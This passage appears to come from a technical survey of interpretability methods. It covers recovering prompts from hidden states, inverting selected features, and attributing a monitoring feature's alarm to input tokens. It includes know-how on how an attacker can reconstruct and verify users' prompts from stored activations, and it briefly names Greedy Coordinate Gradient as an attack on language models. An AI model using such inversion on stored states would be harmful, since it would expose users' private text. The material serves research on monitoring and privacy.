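In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, von Strauss found that the layers met this condition at 8 bits, while the deeper layers failed it at 4 bits, which is where the collisions appeared. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a layer can fail it without a collision. The rounding was crude, because the largest number in a layer set the scale for the whole layer. A finer method might well have caused fewer collisions at 4 bits.

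Von Strauss also compared only the states at the last position. Two prompts that collide there may still have different states at earlier positions, which SIPIT would use, so these collisions are less of an obstacle to it. Prompt length may be a greater concern when recovering a prompt from a single state. Among the pairs hardest to tell apart, the distance between the last states, divided by the number of differing tokens, shrank as prompts grew longer, especially in the larger models. The longest prompts in this comparison had 512 tokens, far fewer than many real prompts.

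### Gradient search without a guarantee

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies a search that relies more heavily on gradients. The method, tested on GPT-2 Small, also works through the positions in order, but it adjusts the free vector for up to a set number of steps before trying any tokens. It then tests a limited number of tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the vector. If none of them reproduces the observed state, it chooses the nearest one, which may be wrong.

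With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, the method recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. Słowikowski and Majewski credit the wider candidate search for the improvement, but the number of steps also doubled. In their separate test of the step limit, the method recovered 84% with 2,000 steps and 2,000 candidates. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the extra steps may account for about half the gain.

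A wider search predictably helps, since 10,000 candidates are about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary. Testing every token would always find the right one. On the same 100 prompts, the published SIPIT code recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the wider search recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

The new method is therefore no better at recovering prompts, but its errors are informative. Most of the wrongly recovered tokens, 417 of 542, began with a space, which usually marks the start of a word. The most frequent individual errors were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of common function words lie close together, so a small error in the vector can make a neighbouring token the nearest. This is plausible, but they give counts rather than error rates. Function words are the most common words in English, so they would top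 the list even if all tokens were equally hard to recover.

The errors rarely involved names, technical terms or numbers, so the parts of a text most likely to be sensitive may be the easiest to recover. An attacker can check the result without the original text by running the model on the recovered tokens and comparing the resulting hidden states with the original ones. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones. Both groups of researchers conclude that hidden states need the same protection as the text. Operators of a monitoring system therefore can't protect users' privacy by storing the hidden states at all positions instead of the prompts.

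### From a known prompt to a feature

People who interpret features usually have the prompt already, so they learn nothing new by recovering it. Injectivity also doesn't usefully carry over from the hidden state to a single feature. An SAE unit is exactly zero for most texts. A probe's reading stored at 16 bits has at most 65,536 possible values, while GPT-2 has about 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts. Many prompts must therefore share a value, so inverting one feature is a different problem from inverting a hidden state.

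If different prompts always lead to different states, then replacing any token changes the last hidden state at least slightly. This is true even of tokens in the Wikipedia passages before the quick brown fox, which had no effect on the next word. So to call a token a source of the feature, we have to measure how much replacing it changes the feature's value, not just show that the hidden state depends on it.

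## Inverting one selected feature

Researchers were inverting the internal representations of image networks long before language models became their main subject. The classic method adjusts an input until the network's representation of it matches a target. This is a search for a member of the target's preimage, the set of all inputs that produce it. The target can also be the value of a single feature, but then a great many inputs match it, and the search returns only one of them.

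### Searching for a matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wrote the search as a minimisation problem:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi_0 \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the network's representation of an image $x$, and $\Phi_0$ is the target. The regulariser $R(x)$ penalises images that look unnatural, such as those with extreme pixel values or abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The search starts from random noise and uses gradients to change all the pixels slightly at each step.

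The result of the inversion depends on the starting point and the regulariser. For example, let the input be two numbers, the feature be $f = x_1 + x_2$, and the target be 1. With no regulariser, a search that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), while one that starts at (2, 0) ends at (1.5, –0.5), because each gradient step changes both numbers equally. A light penalty on $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ leads every search to a point near (0.5, 0.5), and a penalty on $x_1^2$ alone leads to (0, 1). The feature is 1, or very nearly 1, at all of these points, so we can't use its value to choose between them.

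The same thing happens with real images. From the 1,000 numbers in the last layer of a standard image classifier, Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained five different reconstructions of one photograph, all of which produced nearly the same numbers in the network. Reconstructing a photograph of a flamingo produced several copies of the bird, or of its parts, at different places and sizes.

Weakening the regulariser a hundredfold reduced the mismatch at the last layer from 8.5% to 5.3% of the average distance between two images' representations. But when the researchers weakened it considerably, the result barely resembled a natural image, although it still matched the target very well. They chose the regulariser's weights partly by eye, to get pictures that made visual sense. Much of what makes such a picture recognisable therefore comes from the regulariser.

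Mahendran and Vedaldi studied what information a representation preserves, as distinct from how the network computes it. Their follow-up, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), uses the same kind of objective to find images that strongly activate a chosen part of the network. Neither search requires the image that originally activated the feature, so neither can show which part of that image was responsible.

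### Moving between discrete tokens

Tokens, unlike pixel values, can't be changed gradually, so in a language model the optimiser searches the continuous space of embeddings and usually stops at a vector that belongs to no token. Replacing this vector with the nearest token's embedding changes the feature's value, sometimes by a lot. SIPIT avoids this problem by running the model on actual tokens and comparing whole hidden states. But if the target is only one feature's value, which is a single number, many wrong tokens may pass the check.

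*Language Model Features*, a post on a personal research blog, shows how badly the conversion to tokens can go. Testing every single token in GPT-2's vocabulary takes about two seconds. The tokens that most strongly activated the first four neurons after the first layer were "Pwr", "Claud", "Peb" and "View". Gradient descent on the embeddings gave "for", "im", "G" and "$". A variant that keeps the free vector close to a single token gave "cris", "Cola", "Cass" and "Holt".

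The same post reports that, in Meta's Llama models, the method gave identical answers for the same neurons in models of different sizes, and even in an untrained model. The answers for the first three neurons were the markers for an unknown token, the start of a text and the end of a text, which are the first three entries in Llama's vocabulary, in that order. This suggests that the answers came from the conversion back to tokens rather than from anything the neurons detect. That is a simpler explanation than a surprising similarity between the models, which is how the blogger interprets the result.

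Later methods search among real tokens. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack on language models that uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then runs the model on the altered prompts. The algorithm looks for prompts that best trade off a high feature value against fluency, so fluency takes the place of the image regulariser. *ContextBench* (2025) likewise says that earlier methods for text had only partial success, on smaller models, because tokens are discrete.

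Fluency may matter less than one would expect. In *ADAPT* (2026), three raters, including an author of the paper, judged prompts found for 60 SAE features. Even when prompts weren't required to be fluent, those that activated the feature more strongly tended to be easier to interpret (a correlation of 0.645), and nearly all of the most strongly activating ones made sense to the raters. This helps someone who wants to know what a feature detects in general, but not a reviewer who has to explain one particular alarm.

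### Sampling inputs with InversionView

One way to deal with many matching inputs is to collect a lot of them and see what they have in common. This is the approach of Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*. They define the information in an activation $z$ by the set

$$B = \{x : D(a(x), z) \le \epsilon\}$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation that a text $x$ produces at the same place in the model, $D$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. If every text in the set has John as its subject and the texts differ in everything else, then the activation encodes that the subject is John.

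There are too many possible texts to test them all, so the researchers train a second network, the decoder, on pairs of activations and the texts that produced them. Given a new activation, the decoder generates texts that might have produced it. To get a varied sample, the researchers add noise to the activation and let the decoder choose less likely tokens. They then run every text through the original model and keep those within the threshold. This check keeps the decoder's bad guesses out of the set, but the decoder may fail to generate some kinds of text that belong there.

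The clearest demonstration uses a small model trained to count letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it has to answer 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. Huang and colleagues took a text that asked about "g", which occurred three times, and looked for other texts with a matching activation at the letter after the bar. Before the first layer's MLP, all the matching texts also asked about "g", but some contained three "g"s and others four. After the MLP, only texts with three matched.

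In the next layer, attention copies the result to the colon. The texts that matched the activation there still had a count of three, but they asked about other letters, such as "c" or "m". The activation at the colon no longer depends much on which letter was counted. The source tokens are still the three "g"s that produced the count, and Huang and colleagues confirmed this path by replacing the outputs of individual attention heads. Someone who had only the matching texts would have no reason to look for a "g".

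Sometimes the shared property is a word. The researchers studied GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". For one attention head, all the matching texts had the name "Justin" in Mary's role, so a reader can look for this name in the original sentence. An earlier study had identified 26 heads for this task, and the method disagreed with the earlier interpretation in only three cases.

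The threshold has to be chosen carefully. If the activation is the hidden state at the last position, injectivity implies that a threshold of zero would leave only the original prompt, while a very large threshold would admit almost any text. Huang and colleagues varied it until they could read coherent concepts from the set, so the result depends partly on what the researcher considers coherent. It also depends on the decoder's training texts. If the decoder were trained only on film reviews, all the matching texts would be film reviews, and "film" would wrongly appear to be part of what the activation encodes.

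The largest model in these experiments was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers worked with whole activation vectors and left parts of them, such as a single direction, to future work.

### Keeping only words from the input

We could instead require the answer to consist of tokens from the input. *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (Hou and Castanon, 2023) does this for classifiers built on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. The final component of such models, the language-model head, turns the hidden state at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Hou and Castanon apply this head to the hidden states of an earlier layer and discard all tokens that don't occur in the input.

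They combine these probabilities with a gradient score $c_i$, which estimates how much the hidden state at position $i$ contributes to the classifier's decision. The score of input token $t$ is

$$s_t = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i p_{it}\, c_i\Big)$$

where $p_{it}$ is the probability that the head gives to token $t$ at position $i$. Suppose that in "The film was not good." only the full stop has a gradient score, and that it is 2. If the head gives 0.5 to the full stop, 0.3 to "bad", 0.1 to "good" and 0.05 to "not", then the full stop scores 1, "good" scores 0.2 and "not" scores 0.1. The method drops "bad" because it isn't in the sentence, although it is the best description of the verdict.

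In the example, a high probability for "good" shows only that the hidden state resembles those from which the head predicts "good". The method's main assumption is that the information also came from that word. Training fits the head to the last layer only, and Hou and Castanon conjecture that it can decode earlier layers too. The method also gives one score to each distinct token, so if "good" occurs twice, it can't show which occurrence mattered.

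The researchers revealed the words of a text in order of their scores and measured how quickly the classifier reached the right answer. On film-review sentences, the average accuracy was 0.867 with scores from layer 7, compared with 0.797 for gradient scores at the embeddings of the same model. The results for news articles were mixed. The best layer reached 0.895, slightly below the 0.905 of a slower method that runs the model many times. When the researchers hid words instead, so that lower accuracy is better, the gap was much larger, at 0.739 against 0.567. The figures for the new method come from its best layers, so the comparison somewhat favors it.

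These tests concern the classifier's decision. To explain a feature $f = w \cdot h$ read at the full stop, we would replace the decision with $f$. If we decode the layer where $f$ is read, the gradient score is $f$ at the full stop and zero everywhere else, so the formula reduces to $s_t = p_{6t} f$ when $f$ is positive. The ranking of the words then depends only on the head's probabilities and not on $w$, so a verdict feature and a punctuation feature that are both active at the full stop would get the same explanation. The method can distinguish them only if we decode an earlier layer, where the gradient scores differ between features.

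### Describing an activation in words

Since 2025, much of the work on reading activations has used language models that answer questions about them in plain English. *Activation Oracles* (2025) builds on an earlier method called LatentQA, whose training data pair activations with questions and answers (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The researchers insert the activations at placeholder tokens in a prompt and add a question. In an example from *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), the question is about a model's conversational style, and the answer is "A pirate-like style". This answer doesn't identify any word that led to the style, though it may be correct and useful.

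Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from this description alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the method uses reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. The descriptions therefore can't be checked against known answers, but researchers can measure how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

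This training objective explains why a description need not include a token position. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies a typical version to the open model Qwen3-8B. The describing model receives the activation at one position, and its reward increases as the reconstruction error falls. "A negative verdict on a film" may be enough to reconstruct most of the activation at our full stop. Adding that the verdict came from "not" at position 4 and "good" at position 5 would increase the reward only if it improved the reconstruction. The input may also not come from a prompt. An activation oracle accepts the direction of an SAE feature, which has no source tokens by itself.

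Reconstruction is also a weak test of whether the description is true. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the reconstructions for three Claude models capture about 60% to 80% of the variation between activations, but that measure compares vectors and doesn't check the text's claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar decoder whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Its developer took this mainly as evidence that the reconstruction worked, and linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did.

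For a reviewer, false statements about the prompt are the bigger danger. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions from natural language autoencoders make verifiably false claims about the input, at a rate that doesn't fall with more training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, so they may become more informative without making false claims less often. A reviewer can easily check whether a phrase mentioned in a description is in the prompt, but needs a separate test to find out whether it contributed to the feature.

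### Sending the feature back through the same computation

All the methods so far except Hou and Castanon's start from the activation alone, so they lose the connection to the prompt. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, proposes keeping this connection by running the model on the actual text, storing the values from every stage of the computation, and then sending the selected representation backwards through these stages to the input embeddings. The method does not search for an input, so the result does not depend on a starting point or a regulariser for natural-looking inputs.

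Backpropagation works backwards through a network to compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to earlier values, but it doesn't undo the network's computation. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 10, so an input of 3 becomes 30. Sending 30 back through the stage by backpropagation multiplies it by 10 again, which gives 300 instead of the original 3.

Shu corrects this with a linear map for each stage, which he fits on a set of calibration texts. If $r$ is the backward signal that arrives at a stage and $h$ the activation that was really there, the map $G$ minimises

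$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G r - h \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert G \rVert^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the calibration texts and the second term keeps the map from becoming too large. This is ordinary ridge regression and has an exact solution. In the example, $G$ would come out close to 0.01, which turns 300 back into 3.

A fixed map isn't enough if a stage behaves differently from one text to the next, as attention does. If the factor is 8 for another text, an input of 3 becomes 24, the backward signal is 192, and $G$ gives 1.92 instead of 3. The method detects the error by sending the estimate forward again with the factor for this text, which gives 15.36 instead of 24. A second fitted map turns this shortfall into a correction, and the corrected estimate becomes the starting point for the next stage back.

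At the end, there is one estimated vector $\hat{e}_q$ for each input position $q$. Shu calls its share of the total squared length the inverse energy:

$$E_q = \frac{\lVert \hat{e}_q \rVert^2}{\sum_r \lVert \hat{e}_r \rVert^2}$$

Unlike a list of matching texts or a description, this gives a number for every token in the original prompt.

Most of Shu's experiments use image networks. The only language model is GPT-2 Small, with the maps fitted on two separate samples of 4,096 Wikipedia passages. The main language tests invert the whole combined output of the attention heads in layer 6 at the last token. This is a vector of 768 numbers, not a single feature in the sense of a probe or an SAE unit. The method can also select some of the 768 numbers, and extending it to an arbitrary direction looks straightforward.

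One test used 72 contexts of 16 tokens, each ending in an ambiguous word such as "bank" or "bat". In each context, Shu marked three to five cue words that settle the ambiguous word's meaning. The cues received 0.350 of the inverse energy, compared with 0.160 for random sets of the same number of words at similar positions. The difference of 0.190 has a 95% interval of 0.096 to 0.297, so the method points to relevant words more often than chance.

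It is much less clear that the fitted maps are responsible for this. The difference between cues and random words was only 0.012 larger than for the raw backward signal, with an interval from –0.064 to 0.097, so the raw signal must already have had a difference of about 0.178. The maps mainly moved energy away from the last token, whose share fell from 0.511 to 0.169, and random words gained nearly as much as cues did. In relative terms, cues stood out more in the raw signal, where they had about 3.2 times the energy of random words, compared with 2.2 times after the correction. Multiplying gradients by the input embeddings, one of the scoring methods in the next section, gave a difference of 0.173.

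The other test gives better evidence for the correction. It used 80 sentences in which a noun close to the verb differs in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does in "The keys to the cabinet are". The raw signal had slightly less energy at the position that matters for agreement than at the distracting noun. The full method reversed this in both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, with an average gain of 0.046 (interval 0.027 to 0.066). But the first map alone did 0.031 better than both maps together, so the second correction made the result worse here.

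These results have several limitations. Shu, an independent researcher, is the preprint's only author and wrote the test contexts himself. He tried six layers and chose layer 6 because the difference between cues and random words was largest there. He discloses this, but the intervals don't account for the choice, and 0.190 is probably somewhat too high an estimate for new sentences. When he inverted positions other than the last, the method could also assign substantial energy to later tokens, which cannot have influenced the representation because each position in the model depends only on itself and earlier tokens.

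Shu also took the representation from one text and sent it back through the stored computation of another. The result resembled the second text's own inverse more than the first's, with cosine similarities of 0.496 and 0.189. Shu takes this as confirmation that the method uses the actual computation. But it may also mean that two different features in the same prompt would produce fairly similar energy profiles. That would be a problem for anyone trying to explain one particular feature, because the reviewer would learn more about the prompt than about the alarm.

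Like the norms in Hidden Token Attribution, inverse energy has no sign. Shu's causal tests remove parts of the attention output and measure the effect on the model's next-token prediction. They don't replace the cue words in the text, so we don't yet know whether the words with the most energy also change the representation most.

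## Scoring input tokens for a hidden feature

An older family of methods gives each token a positive or negative score, unlike inverse energy, which has no sign. Researchers developed these methods to explain a model's output, such as the probability of the next word or of a "negative" label. We can explain a hidden feature instead by replacing the output with the feature's value $f$ at a chosen layer and position and leaving the rest of the method unchanged.

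This works because $f$, like the output, is a single number that the model computes from the token embeddings. The layers above the one where we read $f$ don't affect the scores, and in a GPT-type model, tokens after the position where we read $f$ score zero. An SAE unit that isn't firing has a gradient of zero for every token, so to find out why it isn't firing, we have to explain the number inside the ReLU, $w \cdot h + b$.

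### Three ways to score a token

Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, and $\nabla_{e_i} f$ the gradient of the feature with respect to that embedding. Gradient times input is the dot product of the two:

$$e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f(e)$$

It takes the slope of $f$ at the actual text and assumes the slope stays the same down to an embedding of zero.

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced in 2017, uses the average slope instead. It starts from a baseline input $e'$, moves in a straight line to the actual embeddings, and averages the gradients along the way:

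$$(e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\, d\alpha$$

For text, the paper suggests using zero vectors as the baseline. Researchers approximate the integral by averaging the gradients at a number of points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. The exact scores add up to $f(e) - f(e')$, a property called completeness, so researchers can check whether they used enough points by comparing the sum of the approximate scores with this difference.

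Single-token ablation compares the feature's value with and without the token:

$$f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$, or with a neutral token in its place. Scoring every token in a 3,000-token prompt takes 3,000 extra runs of the model.

### Two functions with the same integrated gradients

Two small functions show how much the three scores can differ. Let $x_1$ be 1 if one word is present and 0 if it is absent, and let $x_2$ do the same for a second word. Both words are present in the input, and the baseline is $x_1 = x_2 = 0$.

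The first function is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the part of the earlier miniature that detects "not" together with "good". The second is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. It might describe a verdict feature for "The film was terrible, just awful.", where either adjective alone brings the feature to its maximum. Both functions equal 1 when both words are present and 0 when neither is.

| Score for the two words | $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ | $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ |
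|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Loss from removing one word | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Ablation tests whether the feature would stay active without a given word. In the first function, both words are necessary, so removing either one reduces the feature's value to zero. In the second, either word is enough, so removing just one changes nothing and both words score zero. A reviewer who saw only these two scores might wrongly conclude that neither adjective contributed to the alarm.

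Gradient times input measures sensitivity to small changes. The second function is flat once the sum exceeds 1, so a slightly weaker "terrible" would not change its output. This is gradient saturation, which Ferrando and colleagues list among the method's known weaknesses.

Gradient times input agrees with ablation in the table only by coincidence. If we raise the threshold in the first function from 1 to 1.5, the function's value falls to 0.5 and removing either word lowers it by 0.5, but gradient times input still gives each word a score of 1.

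Integrated gradients averages each word's slope along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The first function has a slope of 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, and the second function has the reverse, so each word scores 0.5 in both. These scores add up to the feature's total rise and don't miss the saturated words, but they can't distinguish two words that are both necessary from two that are each sufficient.

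### Carrying one vector per token through the layers

Gradient methods treat the network as one function. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, open it up and keep separate accounts for the input tokens. They write each hidden state as a sum with one vector for every input token:

$$h_i^l = \sum_k h_{i \leftarrow k}^l$$

The vector $h_{i \leftarrow k}^l$ is the part of the hidden state at position $i$ that comes from token $k$. Before the first layer, the whole vector at each position comes from the token at that position. The method then sends each part through the network separately.

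Attention is easy to divide in this way if we hold the attention weights fixed, because a head then only multiplies and adds. Suppose a head in a BERT-type model gives a weight of 0.6 from the full stop to the position of "good", where the hidden state already contains a part from "not" as well as a part from "good". The head multiplies both parts by its matrix and adds 0.6 of each result to the hidden state at the full stop. "Not" therefore gets credit at the full stop even if the head gave no weight to the position of "not".

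Layer normalisation divides a vector by its standard deviation, which depends on all the parts, so DecompX divides every part by the standard deviation of the whole vector. Many layers also add constants, called biases, that don't come from any token, so DecompX distributes them among the parts. A part gets more of a bias if it is long and points in nearly the same direction as the bias or nearly the opposite one.

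The main obstacle is the MLP's activation function, since the ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. DecompX replaces the function with a line through the origin that gives the same output for the given input. If a neuron receives 4 and outputs 3, the slope is 0.75. If the 4 is the sum of 5 from "good" and –1 from "film", then "good" contributes 3.75 to the output and "film" contributes –0.75. The contributions add up exactly to the real hidden state, but other ways of dividing the 3 would do so too.

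A linear approximation can miss an important effect. If a ReLU neuron receives 3 from "good" and –4 from "not", its output and slope are both 0. The neuron therefore adds nothing to either word's score, even though "not" prevented "good" from activating it.

Under these rules, DecompX gives 0.5 and 0.5 for both functions above, the same as integrated gradients. If we leave out the biases, an option Modarressi and colleagues offer, it gives 1 and 1 for the first function. DecompX's scores therefore depend on choices such as whether to include the biases. Integrated gradients involves no such choices once the baseline is fixed. Its scores depend only on the function, not on how it is programmed, a property that *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls implementation invariance.

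Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT models they had trained to classify text. They masked different shares of the highest-scoring words and measured the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. On film-review sentences, the average drop was 0.627 with DecompX, 0.340 with integrated gradients and 0.310 with gradient times input. DecompX also did best on the other three datasets.

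The comparison is somewhat unfair to the gradient methods because the researchers scored each token by the length of its gradient vector, which discards the sign. Words that count against the predicted class can then rank near the top, and masking them raises that class's probability. DecompX keeps the sign because it sends the decomposed parts through the classifier's final component, and its results got much worse without that component. Some of DecompX's lead therefore probably comes from keeping the sign rather than from the decomposition.

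For a feature, the direction $w$ takes the place of the final component, so token $k$ should get the score $w \cdot h_{i \leftarrow k}^l$, which has a sign and depends on the feature. Using the length of $h_{i \leftarrow k}^l$ would give token $k$ the same score for every feature at position $i$.

### A truthfulness probe traced to tokens

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, apply the same idea to GPT-type models and compute exactly this score. They divide each neuron's output with a softmax. If the parts from the input tokens contribute $a_1, a_2, \dots$ to the neuron's input, then token $k$ gets the share

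$$\frac{\exp(a_k)}{\sum_m \exp(a_m)}$$

The shares add up to 1 and are always positive, so even a token that contributed nothing gets a share. With contributions of 2, 0 and 0, the first token gets about 79% of the output and the other two get 11% each. If 99 other tokens contributed nothing, the first would get only 7%, which suggests this could be a problem for long prompts. Larger contributions make the shares more unequal, so we can't tell from the formula how serious the problem is in a real model.

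The main experiment on features used a linear probe for truthfulness. The researchers gave chat models a question together with a false statement and masked the tokens that contributed most to the probe's "untruthful" reading. They compared this with TACS, an earlier method that masks the tokens whose own hidden states a probe classifies as untruthful, rather than the tokens that cause the reading.

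Llama-2-7b-chat answered 57.5% of one set of factual prompts correctly without the false statement and 10.2% with it. Masking with TACS raised accuracy to 25.7%, and masking the same number of tokens with DePass raised it to 43.1%. DePass did better than TACS in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The two exceptions were small Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions.

This is good but indirect evidence that the two kinds of tokens differ in practice. Hong and colleagues measured the model's answers, not the probe's reading, and a model can answer better simply because the false statement has become unreadable. One of their examples also gives reason for caution. In a sentence that begins "The artist lives in Berlin, the capital of", the token "capital" contributed –8.25 to the truthfulness reading and "Berlin" contributed –2.02. But the opening "The" contributed –2.00, and that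 word can hardly make the statement false.

### The chain rule through a sparse autoencoder

Other researchers start from a decision, find the SAE features that matter for it, and then trace those features back to the input. Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, do this for ModernBERT, a BERT-type model that they trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease from text versions of patients' records. They place an SAE at the last layer and give each feature $a_i$ an importance $\psi_i$ for the diagnosis. The chain rule then passes the importance on to each number $x_k$ in the input embeddings:

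$$\Phi_k = \sum_i \psi_i \, \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_k}$$

Adding up $\Phi_k$ over the numbers in a token's embedding would give one score per token. If we set $\psi_i$ to 1 for one feature and 0 for all others, the formula gives the plain gradient of that feature, which measures sensitivity. We would have to multiply this gradient by the embedding to get gradient times input.

Summing scores over several features can hide an input number's effect on each one. For example, if one feature has an importance of 2 and a gradient of 0.5 for that number, and another has an importance of –1 and a gradient of 1, the total is 0 even though the number affects both features. Someone who wants to explain a single feature should therefore compute its scores separately.

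The chain rule is also exact only if $\psi_i$ is a derivative. The framework takes importance values from six methods, including ablation and the features' activations. Multiplying these values by a gradient gives a plausible score, but the scores needn't add up to a change in the diagnosis or in any feature.

Mamalakis and colleagues judged the scores mainly by how concentrated they were and how little they changed when the input changed slightly. By this standard, the SAE made little difference to gradient methods. For patients with Alzheimer's, one gradient method's instability was 5.61 without the SAE and 5.63 with it. The SAE had a much larger effect on a separate network that combines the six methods' scores, reducing its instability from 5.05 to 1.62.

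Stability is weak evidence that the scores are correct, because a method that gives every token the same score is perfectly stable. A stronger test would change the highest-scoring tokens and measure whether the SAE feature's activation changes.

### Pairs of tokens in Siamese encoders

For some features, a score per token isn't enough. Siamese encoders turn two texts $a$ and $b$ into vectors with the same network, and compare them with a dot product:

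$$s = \text{enc}(a) \cdot \text{enc}(b)$$

If we hold the second text fixed, its vector serves as the direction $w$, and $s$ is an ordinary feature of the first text. But we can't tell from a score for "coffee" in one text which word it matched in the other.

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extend integrated gradients to pairs. In effect, they use it to divide each text's vector into one part per token, $c_i$ for the first text and $d_j$ for the second. The score of a pair is the dot product of its parts:

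$$A_{ij} = c_i \cdot d_j$$

The scores of all pairs add up to the similarity $s$. In an example with a similarity of 0.82, the method matched "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other, and "coffee" with "coffee".

The scores add up exactly only if the baseline has zero similarity with every text. The researchers used a row of padding tokens as the baseline and subtracted its vector from all others. They also replaced the usual cosine similarity with the dot product, then retrained the model. The best altered model scored 1.7 points lower on a similarity benchmark than the standard one. More importantly, the method explains the altered model and can't be applied directly to one already in use.

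The integral was also hard to compute accurately. In the main model, 50 points were enough to attribute the similarity to the hidden states at layer 9 with an error of about 0.005. Layer 7 needed 1,000 points, and for earlier layers the error had not started to shrink after 2,500. The example with "not" and "good" therefore attributes the similarity to hidden states at layer 9, where the state at "good" may already contain a lot of information from "not", as the BERT experiments showed. In a RoBERTa model, 2,500 points brought the error down to about 0.01 even for the input tokens.

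A short list of the highest-scoring pairs can be misleading. The top 5% of pairs accounted for 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points because many scores are negative and cancel others. To keep the standard deviation within 5%, Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of all pairs.

### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients explains the difference between a text and a baseline, so a different baseline may give different scores. Suppose the baseline keeps "not" and removes only "good", the point (1, 0). In the first small function, "not" then scores 0 and "good" scores 1. In the second, both score 0. This baseline distinguishes the two functions, which the zero baseline couldn't do, but only because the scores now measure the same thing as ablation, the effect of removing "good" alone.

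For text, no baseline is obviously neutral. A zero vector is not the embedding of any word, and neither are most points between it and a real embedding, so the model processes inputs unlike any in its training data. Padding tokens are real tokens, but models usually learn to ignore them during training. Ferrando and colleagues mention later versions of the method adapted to discrete words.

Defenders of baselines reasonably argue that every explanation involves a comparison, and that stating the baseline at least makes it explicit. This helps users who have a comparison in mind, such as the same request without its technical terms, but not those who accept the software's default baseline and read the scores as facts about the words.

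### Randomisation tests

Modarressi and colleagues cite the "sanity checks" of Adebayo and colleagues (2018) among the reasons to doubt gradient-based methods. These checks recompute the scores after replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. If the scores hardly change, they can't explain anything the network learned. The inversion method that gave the same tokens for a trained and an untrained Llama model would fail this test.

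Gradient times input could mislead because it multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding, so a token whose embedding has an unusually large norm tends to get a large score in any network. We can compare the scores with those from a randomised network and trust only the differences. But passing this test is weak evidence that the scores are right, since they can depend on the trained weights and still be wrong.

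For a hidden feature, randomising the direction $w$ is also a sensible check. If a random direction at the same position gives the same top tokens, the scores reflect the prompt or the general contents of the hidden state, not the feature that set off the alarm.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) presents the most far-reaching objection. It concerns methods that are linear as well as complete in the sense given above. Linear means that if a model is just a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, satisfy both conditions.

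Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly increasing an input raises or lowers the output, and decides by looking at the score. Let sensitivity and specificity be the guaranteed rates of correct answers in the two cases. The theorem states that for any rule based on the scores,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Guessing by coin toss scores 1. The proof assumes that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions with a few pieces, which is true of ordinary neural networks. It also assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

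An example with one input, whose baseline is 0 and actual value is 1, shows why. Three functions all output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value. The first rises steadily, the second reaches 1 early and stays flat, and the third rises to 1.2 and then falls, passing through 1 at the actual value. Completeness requires the input's score to be 1 for all three, although a small increase in the input would raise the first output, leave the second unchanged and lower the third. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can build such functions for any local behaviour and any score. The two small functions in the table also have equal integrated gradients, but their slopes are 1 and 0.

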